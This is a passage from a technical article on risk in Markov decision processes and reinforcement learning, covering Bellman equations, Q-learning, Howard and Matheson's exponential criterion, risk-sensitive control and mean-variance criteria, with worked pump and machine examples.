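# Risk in Markov decision processes and the definitions of safety and risk in reinforcement learning

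## Markov decision processes and what the expected return leaves out

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Richard Bellman published the first formulations in the 1950s, and the model has since spread from operations research into economics, ecology, healthcare and telecommunications. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent is not given the model and has to learn from experience how to act well.

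Research on Markov decision processes and research on reinforcement learning began with the same aim, to collect as much reward as possible on average. Rare runs can still go very badly when the average is good, so from 1972 on researchers proposed other aims to deal with those runs. They described these aims using the words "risk" and "safety", and used each word in several senses.

### States, actions and returns

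An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$ at each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still writes it as $(S, A, p, r, \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The state must therefore record anything from the past that affects those probabilities. For example, if a machine breaks more easily as it wears, the state must include the wear.

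A pump, for example, can be in one of two states, working or broken. While it works, the operator can run it hard, which gives a reward of 10 but breaks the pump before the next step with probability 1/4, or run it gently, which gives a reward of 5 and never breaks it. When it is broken, the only action is to repair it, which gives a reward of −14 and has the pump working again at the next step.

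A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Always run hard, and repair when broken" is a policy. Following it once from a given start produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that serves two purposes (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, and it favours rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at the next step. The pump example uses γ = 0.8, which corresponds to a life of about five steps.

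The return is random. When the operator always runs the pump hard, the return is 50 if the pump never breaks and about −3.3 if it breaks at every opportunity. The expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, is 30. Risk lies in the difference between the random return and this average, so the two terms should be kept distinct. The literature sometimes conflates them. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines "return" as an expectation and then takes the expectation of it.

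### The Bellman equation and how to solve it

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can achieve. Bellman's observation was that these values have to fit together from one step to the next:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}$$

The best expected return from a state, V\*, is the highest value that any available action gives for the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V\* at the next state. For the pump, this gives two equations. V\*(broken) is −14 + 0.8 V\*(working), and V\*(working) is the larger of 10 + 0.8 [¾ V\*(working) + ¼ V\*(broken)] for running hard and 5 + 0.8 V\*(working) for running gently. The solution is 30 for a working pump and 10 for a broken one. Running hard is the better choice, since the expected return from a working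 pump is 29 with one gentle step followed by the best policy, and 25 with gentle running forever.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives continuity and compactness conditions under which this equation has exactly one solution and some stationary policy is optimal. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, based only on the current state, so the operator need not remember how much money the pump has made so far. This works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which lets a single number per state summarize the entire future. Most of the difficulty in handling risk comes from giving up this property.

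Value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess for the values, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each such update is called a sweep. If both states start at zero, the value of the working pump goes to 10, then 13.2, then 16.72, and eventually converges to 30. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after twenty sweeps the pump's values are within 0.35 of the exact ones.

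Policy iteration improves the policy directly. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes a loop that starts with any policy and computes its values by solving a set of linear equations. It then checks in each state whether a different first action would do better, switches wherever one would, and repeats. Suppose the operator starts with gentle running, which has values of 25 and 6. Running hard once and then going back to gentle running would give 10 + 0.8 (¾ × 25 + ¼ × 6) = 26.2, which beats 25, so the policy changes to hard running. Its values are 30 and 10, no switch improves on them, and the loop stops. The loop always stops on a finite problem, because there are finitely many policies and each switch leads to a strictly better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same guarantee for both methods,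 that after $k$ rounds the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the error at the start.

That guarantee applies to the values of state-action pairs, written $Q(s,a)$. Each is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. For the working pump, $Q$ is 30 for running hard and 29 for running gently. An agent with these values can choose an action without the transition probabilities, by picking the one with the highest $Q$.

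It can also learn Q without them. Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989, needs only a record of what happened: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. After each step it makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

where the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one observation moves the estimate. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error: the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. A positive error means that things went better than the estimate, a negative one that they went worse. (When the policy is fixed and the agent only wants to know its value, the error has the simpler form $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$.)

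Suppose the agent already has the right values for the pump and runs it hard. If the pump survives, the error is 10 + 0.8 × 30 − 30 = +4. If it breaks, the error is 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 30 = −12. The pump survives three times out of four, so the positive and negative errors average to zero, and the estimate fluctuates around 30 without drifting. To make the agent more averse to breakdowns, a designer can give negative errors extra weight at this step.

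Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The usual way to ensure this exploration is to take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

### Two lotteries with the same average

If the reward for gentle running rises from 5 to 6, its return is always 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30. Hard running still averages 30, but its return ranges from about −3.3 to 50. The Bellman equation gives both settings the same value.

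Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz make the same point with two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain, so both average 50. They write that most people take the sure 50, but they cite no experiment. I wouldn't rely on this claim, because psychologists find that people overweight small probabilities and often choose a long shot. The argument holds without it, because some people firmly prefer one lottery to the other, and a criterion based only on the average can't express that preference.

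The classical way to account for risk, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is to average utility instead of money. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each amount, and the decision maker picks the gamble with the highest average utility. If $u$ is concave, so that each further unit adds less utility than the one before, the average utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of receiving its average amount for certain, and the decision maker is risk-averse. If $u$ is a straight line, only the average amount matters, and the decision maker is risk-neutral. Murphy rightly describes maximizing expected reward as an instance of maximizing expected utility, where utility is the return itself.

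Utilities themselves have no natural unit, so one converts back into money. The certain equivalent of a gamble $X$ (many authors write "certainty equivalent") is the sure amount that the decision maker values exactly as much as the gamble:

$$CE(X) = u^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[u(X)]\big)$$

If a person owns nothing but the long shot and their utility is the square root of their total wealth, the average utility is 0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.58. Squaring this gives a certain equivalent of 2.50, so the person would trade a gamble worth 50 on average for 2.50. If the same person also has 10,000 in savings, the gamble's certain equivalent is about 48.87, only slightly below its average.

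The curve is the same in both cases, but it bends far more sharply near zero than at 10,000. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, measures the bend at a given level of wealth $x$:

$$A(x) = -\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)}$$

Doubling every utility doubles the second derivative but changes no decision, so the coefficient divides by the slope to remove this arbitrary scale. For the square root, the coefficient is 1/(2x), which falls as wealth grows. For gambles that are small next to $x$, the certain equivalent lies below the average by roughly half the coefficient times the variance. At a wealth of 10,000, this approximation gives a gap of 1.19 for the lottery ticket, while the true gap is 1.13.

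It is hard to estimate such a coefficient from people's behaviour. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a person's utility curve explains moderate caution over small bets at a range of wealth levels, that person would also have to turn down absurdly favourable large bets. This suggests that an engineer choosing a machine's curve should base it on the losses that matter, not on how somebody feels about a 50-unit bet.

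If we apply a utility function to the return of an MDP, the current state may no longer determine the right action. In our example, the ticket holder with nothing would take a sure 40 in place of the ticket, while the one with 10,000 would keep the ticket. If that choice came up in the middle of an MDP, the right action would depend on how much reward the agent had already collected. The square root of a sum doesn't split into a part for now and a part for later, so the Bellman equation no longer holds in its simple form. One solution is to use a utility function whose Arrow–Pratt coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, which leads to the exponential criterion that Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought to MDPs in 1972.

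### Where a bad outcome comes from

So far the probabilities have been known and correct, and bad runs have been due to chance. The operator knows that the pump breaks one time in four when run hard, but some runs will still contain a string of breakdowns. García and Fernández call this inherent uncertainty. The operator can reduce it only by changing the policy, not by learning more about the pump.

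The model can also be wrong. Suppose the true chance of a breakdown is 1/2. The policy that looked best, with an expected return of 30, is then worth about 15.7, while gentle running at the original pay of 5 would have brought in 25. This loss doesn't depend on bad luck, because the average itself is lower than the operator believes. Small samples can easily lead to mistakes of this size. An engineer who watches eight hard-run steps on such a pump will see two or fewer breakdowns about one time in seven, and will then conclude that the chance is 1/4 or less. García and Fernández call this parameter uncertainty, and here more data does help.

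An agent that is still learning faces a different problem, because collecting data causes the damage. It breaks pumps in the course of learning that running them hard breaks them. García and Fernández criticize most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions", and the random choices in Q-learning are an example. In a common classroom exercise, an agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, with a penalty of 1 per step and 100 per fall. Q-learning correctly learns that the shortest path runs right along the edge. But with one action in ten chosen at random, the agent keeps falling off, because Q-learning calculates the value of each action as if the agent will always choose the best action afterwards and never explore at random.

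Later definitions of risk and safety differ in which of these dangers they address. The exponential criterion treats the probabilities as known and addresses variation in the return due to chance. Robust MDPs address the possibility that the probabilities may be wrong, and work on safe exploration addresses the harm an agent does before it has learned to avoid it.

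## Risk as a constant aversion to uncertain totals: Howard and Matheson, 1972

Ronald Howard had worked on Markov decision processes and on people's attitudes to risk before he combined the two. His *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) introduced policy iteration as a way to maximize expected reward. Over the next few years, at Stanford University, he helped found decision analysis, which applies decision theory to the choices of companies and governments. A decision analyst asks clients what sure amount they would take in place of a gamble, and works out their utility function from the answers.

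In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and James Matheson, of the Stanford Research Institute, maximize the certain equivalent of the total reward instead of its average, for a client whose aversion to risk never changes. They use value iteration when the process has a fixed length and a new form of policy iteration when it goes on forever. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write that most researchers consider this the first work in the field. They also trace the name "risk-sensitive Markov decision process" to it, and many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean only this criterion.

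### Bellman's gold mines

Basu and Ghosh (2016), in *Nonzero-sum Risk-sensitive Stochastic Games on a Countable State Space*, credit the criterion to Richard Bellman instead, citing page 329 of his *Dynamic Programming* (1957). Basu (2023), in *Optimization of Generalized Certainty Equivalents on the Finite Horizon*, repeats the attribution. An earlier report by Bellman and Lehman, *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations* (1953), supports this because it has a section on exponential utility.

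Their problem has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one mining machine. At each stage the owner sends the machine into one of the mines, where it either digs out a fixed share of the remaining gold or breaks for good. An owner who wants the most gold on average should choose the mine with the higher ratio of expected gold from the next dig to the probability that the dig destroys the machine. Suppose a dig at Anaconda yields 10 units of gold with probability 0.5, and a dig at Bonanza yields 2 with probability 0.8. The ratios are 5/0.5 = 10 and 1.6/0.2 = 8, so the owner should send the machine to Anaconda.

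Bellman and Lehman then ask which utility functions let the owner choose the best policy "without regard for the amount already obtained", and find only linear and exponential ones. They use $e^{bz}$ with $b$ positive, which describes an owner who likes risk. For an owner who dislikes risk, each amount of gold $x$ in the ratio becomes $1 - e^{-\theta x}$. At $\theta = 0.2$, the ratios are 0.86 for Anaconda and 1.32 for Bonanza, so this owner starts with Bonanza.

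Bellman had the criterion first, at least for this puzzle. Howard and Matheson extended it to finite MDPs in general, expressed the results as certain equivalents and worked out what happens in the long run.

### Why the utility has to be exponential

Howard and Matheson assume that if a client values a gamble at 40, adding 100 to every prize raises that value to 140. They call this the delta property, according to an online summary of their equations, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes*.

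This assumption leaves very little choice of utility function. Adding 100 to every prize changes neither the variance of a small gamble nor, by assumption, the gap between its average and its certain equivalent. Since that gap is about half the Arrow–Pratt coefficient times the variance, the coefficient must be the same at every level of wealth $x$. Call it θ:

$$-\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)} = \theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad u'(x) = c\,e^{-\theta x} \quad\Rightarrow\quad u(x) = -e^{-\theta x}$$

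The last step drops a scale factor and a constant, neither of which affects any decision. If θ is zero, the slope is constant and the utility is a straight line. For any other θ, the certain equivalent of a return $G$ is

$$CE(G) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta G}\big]$$

which is the exponential criterion. It has the delta property for large gambles as well as small ones. Adding 100 to $G$ multiplies the expectation by $e^{-100\theta}$, and the logarithm turns this factor back into exactly 100.

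The coefficient θ depends on the unit of reward, so θ = 0.01 per dollar is the same as θ = 1 per hundred dollars. One way to interpret θ is that the client is roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with an even chance of winning 1/θ or losing half as much. With θ = 0.05, the client could win 20 or lose 10.

### A Bellman equation that multiplies

Let $v_i(n)$ be the highest certain equivalent that the client can get from state $i$ with $n$ steps left. Action $a$ moves the process from $i$ to $j$ with probability $p^a_{ij}$ and pays $r^a_{ij}$ on the way. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

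$$e^{-\theta v_i(n+1)} = \min_a \sum_j p^a_{ij}\, e^{-\theta r^a_{ij}}\, e^{-\theta v_j(n)}$$

The equation takes a minimum because a risk-averse client wants the expected value of $e^{-\theta G}$ to be small. The reward enters as a factor that multiplies the future value, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation adds the reward to it. Rewards from earlier steps would multiply every action's score by the same factor, so they don't change how the actions rank. The client therefore needs to know only the current state and the number of steps left.

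Value iteration starts from $v_i(0) = 0$ and works backwards. We return to the pump example, with the reward for gentle running reset to its original 5 and no discounting. The table compares the two ways of running a working pump, for a risk-neutral operator and for one with θ = 0.05.

| Steps left | Hard, risk-neutral | Gentle, risk-neutral | Hard, θ = 0.05 | Gentle, θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
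| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 10.9 | 15 |
| 3 | 20.25 | 20 | 18.3 | 20 |

On the last step both operators run the pump hard, because a breakdown can no longer affect later steps. With two steps left both run it gently. With three or more steps left, the risk-neutral operator runs it hard and the risk-averse operator runs it gently. When three steps are left, the pump is worth 15 after a hard run if it survives and −4 if it breaks. The average is 10.25, but the risk-averse operator values this gamble at only 8.3.

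Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, prove that the same backward recursion finds an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous, under suitable continuity conditions. A more general method, published in 2014, covered the same problem but tracked the cost so far as an extra state variable. Chapman and Smith's proof shows that exponential utility doesn't require this extra variable.

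### The long run

If the process never ends and there is no discounting, the total grows without limit. Howard and Matheson therefore look for the policy with the highest certain equivalent per step, which they call the certain equivalent gain.

For a fixed policy, put the transition probabilities and rewards together in one matrix $Q$, with entries

$$q_{ij} = p_{ij}\, e^{-\theta r_{ij}}$$

Each step of the recursion multiplies by $Q$, so $n$ steps multiply by $Q^n$. After many multiplications, the result changes by nearly the same factor every time. That factor is λ, the largest eigenvalue of $Q$. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves alone.) The expected value of $e^{-\theta G}$ after $n$ steps is then close to $c\lambda^n$ for some constant $c$, and the certain equivalent is

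$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln(c\lambda^n) = n\left(-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\lambda\right) - \frac{1}{\theta}\ln c$$

The second term depends on the starting state but stays the same size as $n$ grows. Per step, only the gain remains:

$$g = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\lambda$$

To check the formula, suppose the process gives the same reward $r$ at every step. Then each row of $Q$ sums to $e^{-\theta r}$, which is also the largest eigenvalue, so the formula gives a gain of $r$.

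A more interesting case involves two machines that pay 2 on good days and 0 on bad days. One machine is erratic and stays in the same state overnight with probability 0.5. The other is sticky and stays with probability 0.9. Both have as many good days as bad ones in the long run, so both average 1 per day. For the sticky machine and θ = 1, the matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9\,e^{-2} & 0.1\,e^{-2} \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

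with the good state first. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.902, so the gain is −ln 0.902, or about 0.103. For the erratic machine λ is 0.568 and the gain is 0.566. If somebody offers a sure 0.5 per day, the client will keep the erratic machine but give up the sticky one.

On a randomly chosen day, each machine pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. The erratic machine's bad days are soon offset by good ones, but the sticky machine's bad days come in stretches of ten on average. The sticky machine's monthly total is therefore much more uncertain. The exponential criterion is sensitive to this difference because it applies the utility function to the total.

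### Mean minus variance, and when the approximation fails

For small θ, the criterion reduces to a formula with just the mean and the variance. Expanding the exponential to second order gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta G}\big] \approx 1 - \theta\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\theta^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

Taking the logarithm, again to second order, and dividing by −θ gives

$$CE(G) \approx \mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\theta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

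The next term is θ²/6 times the third central moment, which measures whether the distribution leans towards unusually good or unusually bad outcomes. If $G$ is normally distributed, this term and all later ones are zero, so the formula is exact.

The variance of the total grows by 1 per day for the erratic machine and by 9 per day for the sticky one. The sticky machine's variance grows faster because its daily results are correlated. A single day has a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring days, 0.64 between days two apart, and so on, which gives 1 + 2(0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 9.

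| θ | Erratic, exact gain | Erratic, mean − (θ/2) × variance | Sticky, exact gain | Sticky, mean − (θ/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.616 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.103 | −3.500 |

At θ = 1, the approximation values the sticky machine at −3.5 per day, although the machine never yields less than 0. The exact criterion can't fall below the worst possible return, and approaches it as θ grows without bound.

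The exact figure of 0.103 also implies a strange choice. Over 1,000 days the sticky machine pays about 1,000 in total, and less than 500 in fewer than one run in a million, yet a client with θ = 1 would give it up for a sure 500. The utility of a total $G$ is $-e^{-G}$, so totals of 500 and 1,000 are both almost as good to the client as an infinite total. The client's decision therefore depends almost entirely on runs in which the machine pays next to nothing. The chance of 1,000 bad days in a row is only about 1 in $10^{46}$, but $e^{-500}$ is about $10^{-217}$, so that chance still matters far more to the client than the difference between 500 and 1,000.

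I think the problem here is the choice of θ rather than the criterion. θ = 1 describes somebody who finds an even chance of winning 1 or losing 0.5 barely acceptable, and that degree of caution makes little sense for totals in the hundreds. An engineer should choose θ based on the size of the whole total rather than one day's reward.

### Policy iteration with certain equivalents

To find the policy with the highest gain, Howard and Matheson adapt policy iteration. To evaluate a policy, they solve

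$$e^{-\theta(g + v_i)} = \sum_j p_{ij}\, e^{-\theta(r_{ij} + v_j)}$$

for the gain $g$ and the relative certain equivalents $v_i$, with one of the $v_i$ set to zero. The difference between two of these values is what the client would pay to start in one state rather than the other. To improve the policy, they choose in each state the action with the highest value of

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \sum_j p^a_{ij}\, e^{-\theta(r^a_{ij} + v_j)}$$

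Evaluating a policy is now an eigenvalue problem instead of a set of linear equations.

Without discounting, hard running earns 5.2 per step on average and gentle running earns 5, so a risk-neutral operator runs the pump hard. If the operator with θ = 0.05 starts from the same policy, its gain is only 3.85, and a working pump is worth 17.85 more than a broken one. In the working state, hard running scores 21.7 and gentle running scores 5 + 17.85 = 22.85, so the operator switches. The gain rises to 5, a second check finds nothing better, and the loop stops. Gentle running remains the better choice under much weaker aversion, down to a θ of about 0.0072. An operator at that threshold is roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning 139 or losing 69.

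Howard and Matheson assume that, under every policy, each state eventually leads to every other and the process doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Gentle running violates this assumption because a working pump never breaks. The violation doesn't matter here because a broken pump always works again one step later.

The gain can depend on the starting state even when the long-run average reward does not. Suppose a new machine pays nothing during set-up, remains in set-up each day with probability 0.9, and pays 1 per day forever once it is running. Set-up takes ten days on average, so the long-run average reward is 1 from either state. With θ = 1, the gain is 1 for a running machine but only 0.105 for one in set-up. The probability that set-up lasts $n$ days shrinks like $0.9^n$, while the disutility of a running machine's total, $e^{-n}$, shrinks much faster. The possibility of staying in set-up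 therefore dominates the expected disutility, even though set-up ends with probability 1. Basu and Ghosh credit Uriel Rothblum with extending the theory to finite chains that lack the connectedness Howard and Matheson assumed. For infinitely many states, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that proofs nearly always require θ to be small as well.

Discounting adds a further complication. It multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the client's effective aversion to gambles over later rewards declines with time. Jaquette showed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that the best policy may then change from step to step. In 1987, Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel studied the entire probability distribution of the discounted return, which satisfies a Bellman-like equation. For example, the return from running a working pump hard has the same distribution as 10 plus 0.8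 times the return from whichever state comes next. Anyone who knows the whole distribution can apply any utility function to it.

All these methods need the transition probabilities. Vivek Borkar proposed a version of Q-learning for the exponential criterion in 2002.

### Jacobson and Whittle: the criterion in control engineering

A year after Howard and Matheson's paper, David Jacobson applied the exponential criterion to a standard problem in control engineering. The system is linear, the noise has a normal distribution, and the cost grows with the squares of the error and the control effort. The controller minimizes $(1/\theta)\ln\mathbb{E}[\exp(\theta \times \text{cost})]$, which is the form the criterion takes for costs.

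In the risk-neutral version of this problem, the best control is the same as it would be if the noise were zero. This property is called certainty equivalence and is unrelated to certain equivalents. According to *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Jacobson found that it doesn't hold in its original form under the exponential criterion.

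A one-step example shows why. An object is at position 3 and should be at 0. The controller pushes it by $u$, noise $w$ with variance 1 moves it to $3 + u + w$, and the cost is $u^2$ plus the square of the new position. The expected cost is $u^2 + (3+u)^2 + 1$, so the best push is −1.5, the same as without noise. With θ = 1/4, the exponential criterion becomes $u^2 + 2(3+u)^2$ plus a constant, and the best push is −2. The weight of 2 comes from $1/(1 - 2\theta\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so the best push gets stronger as the noise increases. If θ reaches 1/2, the expected exponential cost is infinite whatever the controller does.

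Basu and Ghosh also credit Jacobson with showing that the problem is equivalent to a deterministic game against an opponent. In the example, the opponent chooses $w$ to maximize the cost minus $2w^2$. The opponent's best move is 1, and the controller's is again −2, the same as if the noise were certain to be 1.

This suggests repairing the principle by planning for a definite but unfavourable value of the noise instead of zero. Peter Whittle developed the theory this way. Whittle (1994) derives a risk-sensitive form of certainty equivalence and argues that it holds even outside the linear problem with normal noise. In 1981, Whittle had also extended Jacobson's work to controllers that can't observe the state directly. For these controllers, the probabilities of the possible current states, given all past observations, are no longer enough to choose the best action. The cost already incurred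 is uncertain and may be correlated with the hidden state, so it no longer cancels out when comparing actions.

### Should aversion be constant?

The best argument for constant aversion is that it lets people make independent decisions separately. If two gambles $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the expectation of $e^{-\theta(X+Y)}$ is the product of the expectations of $e^{-\theta X}$ and $e^{-\theta Y}$, so the certain equivalent of $X+Y$ is the sum of their certain equivalents. A company can let one team run the pump and another run the machines without either knowing the other's results. With a square-root utility, a good month at the machines would change the best way to run the pump.

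With constant aversion, the client also has to specify only one number, and the computation stays small. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz list applications to inventory management, airlines deciding whether to accept a booking at a given fare, and robots that must reach a goal.

The obvious objection to exponential utility is that people's aversion to risk changes with wealth. The person with 10,000 in savings valued the lottery ticket at nearly its average, while the person with nothing would have sold it for 2.50. Under exponential utility, both would name the same price. Exponential utility also has an upper limit, so no prize can make up for the risk of a large enough loss. An operator with θ = 0.05 would refuse a bet with equal chances of winning a billion and losing 14, the price of a single repair, no matter how much money the operator already had.

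This objection matters less when the stakes are small compared with the client's wealth. If a client has a square-root utility and 10,000 in savings, winning 50 lowers the Arrow–Pratt coefficient by about half a percent, and an exponential utility with the same coefficient would lead to almost the same decisions. The objection matters more when an MDP runs long enough to change the client's wealth substantially.

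*A Characterization of the Optimal Certainty Equivalent of the Average Cost* proves that, for the long-run average in a finite process where every state leads to every other, almost any utility function gives the same optimal value as some exponential one. This is only a limited defence of constant aversion, because the matching exponential may be the limiting case θ = 0, which is risk-neutral. For example, when rewards are positive, the risk aversion of a square-root utility fades as the total grows, so in the long run an agent with that utility cares only about the average.

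Over shorter periods, a client whose aversion varies has to keep track of the total so far. Bäuerle and Rieder show in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that adding this total to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, though a much larger one. After 100 steps, the pump could have earned any of about a thousand different totals, and the operator might need a separate decision for each. With exponential utility, the operator can make the same decision whatever the total is.

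## Risk as variance or as the bad tail of the return

When θ is small, the exponential criterion is close to the expected return minus a multiple of the return's variance. Harry Markowitz had proposed this simpler trade-off in 1952 for choosing a portfolio of shares. Among portfolios with the same expected gain, his investor buys the one with the lowest variance. In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) prefer variance to the exponential criterion because decision makers seem to understand variance well, whereas the right value of θ is not intuitive.

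Unexpectedly good results raise the variance as much as unexpectedly bad ones. Many researchers have therefore turned to measures of the bad tail, such as the average return over the worst 5% of runs.

### The variance of the return

*Second order optimality in Markov decision chains* (2017) credits Petr Mandl, Stratton Jaquette and Matthew Sobel with starting systematic research on the variance of rewards in Markov chains. Mandl published *On the variance in controlled Markov chains* (1971) a year before Howard and Matheson's paper.

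*Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion* (Jaquette, 1972) uses variance only to break ties in expected return. Its criterion, moment optimality, ranks policies by highest expected return, then breaks ties by the lowest average of $G^2$, then by the highest average of $G^3$, and so on. If running the pump gently always returns 6, its expected return equals that of running it hard, and moment optimality selects gentle running because its return never varies. If gentle running returns 5.99, moment optimality selects hard running, however variable its return.

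In a second paper, from 1973, Jaquette describes this as being a little risk-averse and proves that some stationary policy is optimal. The proof uses the average of $-e^{-\theta G}$, which is Howard and Matheson's expected utility. When θ is close enough to zero, a difference in the mean outweighs any difference in the variance, so the exponential criterion ranks policies as Jaquette's does.

Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave formulae for the variance itself. The return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Its variance therefore has two sources: the process may land in a better or worse state, and the return from that state is itself uncertain. Let $V(s)$ be the expected return of a fixed policy from state $s$ and $\sigma^2(s)$ the variance. Then

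$$\sigma^2(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\Big\{\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]^2 + \gamma^2 \sigma^2(s')\Big\}$$

The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. When the operator runs the pump hard, this error is +4 three times out of four and −12 otherwise, so its average square is 48. The outcome of a repair is certain, so it adds no variance of its own. With γ² = 0.64, the variance of the return is about 115 for a working pump and 74 for a broken one. The return from a working pump has an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10.7. Gentle running at its original pay of 5 earns 25 with no variance, so an operator who subtracts more than about 0.044 from the average return per unit of variance would choose it over running the pump hard.

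Sobel's formula evaluates a given policy, but it doesn't lead to a good way of finding the best one. Policy iteration works because a higher value at the next state can never make the current state worse, and this property fails when variance is penalized. For example, raising the value of a working pump widens the gap between it and a broken one, which increases the variance.

*Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (Filar, Kallenberg and Lee, 1989) instead penalizes variability in the stream of rewards. It optimizes over state-action frequencies, which record how often each state and action occur together. The average reward and the average squared reward are both linear in these frequencies. The variance of a single reward is the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward, so penalizing it gives a nonlinear program.

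But this variance can differ greatly from the variance of the total. The variance of the total grows nine times as fast for the sticky machine from the previous section as for the erratic one, although the two have the same daily variance. A machine that alternates between 2 and 0 also has that daily variance, but its total over any even number of days is certain. Tamar and colleagues study the variance of the total for this reason.

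### Giving up money to reduce variance

Suppose a decision maker can choose between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble is never worse than the certain return, and half the time it is better. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so its score under mean minus variance is 5 − 25 = −20. The certain return has a score of 0, so it ranks higher.

A smaller penalty doesn't remove the problem. A decision maker who subtracts $c$ times the variance from the expected return still rejects an even chance of 0 and $M$ whenever $M$ is above $2/c$. The problem also remains if the standard deviation replaces the variance. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, the decision maker rejects a free lottery ticket whenever the chance of winning is below 20%, however large the prize.

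Variance is a reasonable measure when a surplus is as unwelcome as a shortfall. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a factory that deposits a material on components that should all be similar. Using variance also does little harm when returns are roughly symmetric, because a policy with less variance then has fewer bad runs.

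In an MDP, the defect can make an agent deliberately refuse rewards. In another example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent can stop with nothing or enter a process that first gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then lets the agent choose a further reward of 0 or 1. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward while keeping its variance at zero. The best policy is to enter, take the further 1 if the first reward was 0, and refuse it if the first reward was 1. The total is then always 1, although the agent could have had 2 whenever the first reward was 1.

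This breaks Bellman's principle that the best action depends only on what can still happen. The agent makes its second choice in the same state with the same options whatever the first payment was, but the right action depends on that payment. If the agent chooses based only on the state, it can't keep the variance at zero after entering, so its best expected total is 0. Adding the total so far to the state lets the agent distinguish the two cases, but it still has to know what it would have done in the other one. Taking 1 after a first payment of 0 reduces the variance only if the agent also refuses 1 after a first payment of 1.

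Choosing randomly between actions can also help, which it never does when the agent only maximizes expected return. Suppose that one action always returns 0, another has a return with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance of the return must not exceed 1/2. Without randomizing, the agent must take the first action. If it instead takes the second with probability 0.29 and the first otherwise, its expected return is 0.29 and the variance stays within the limit.

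### How hard the optimization is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy reaches a given mean while keeping the variance below a given limit. An algorithm that did this quickly in every case could also be used to quickly solve a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Their proof starts from one of these problems, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

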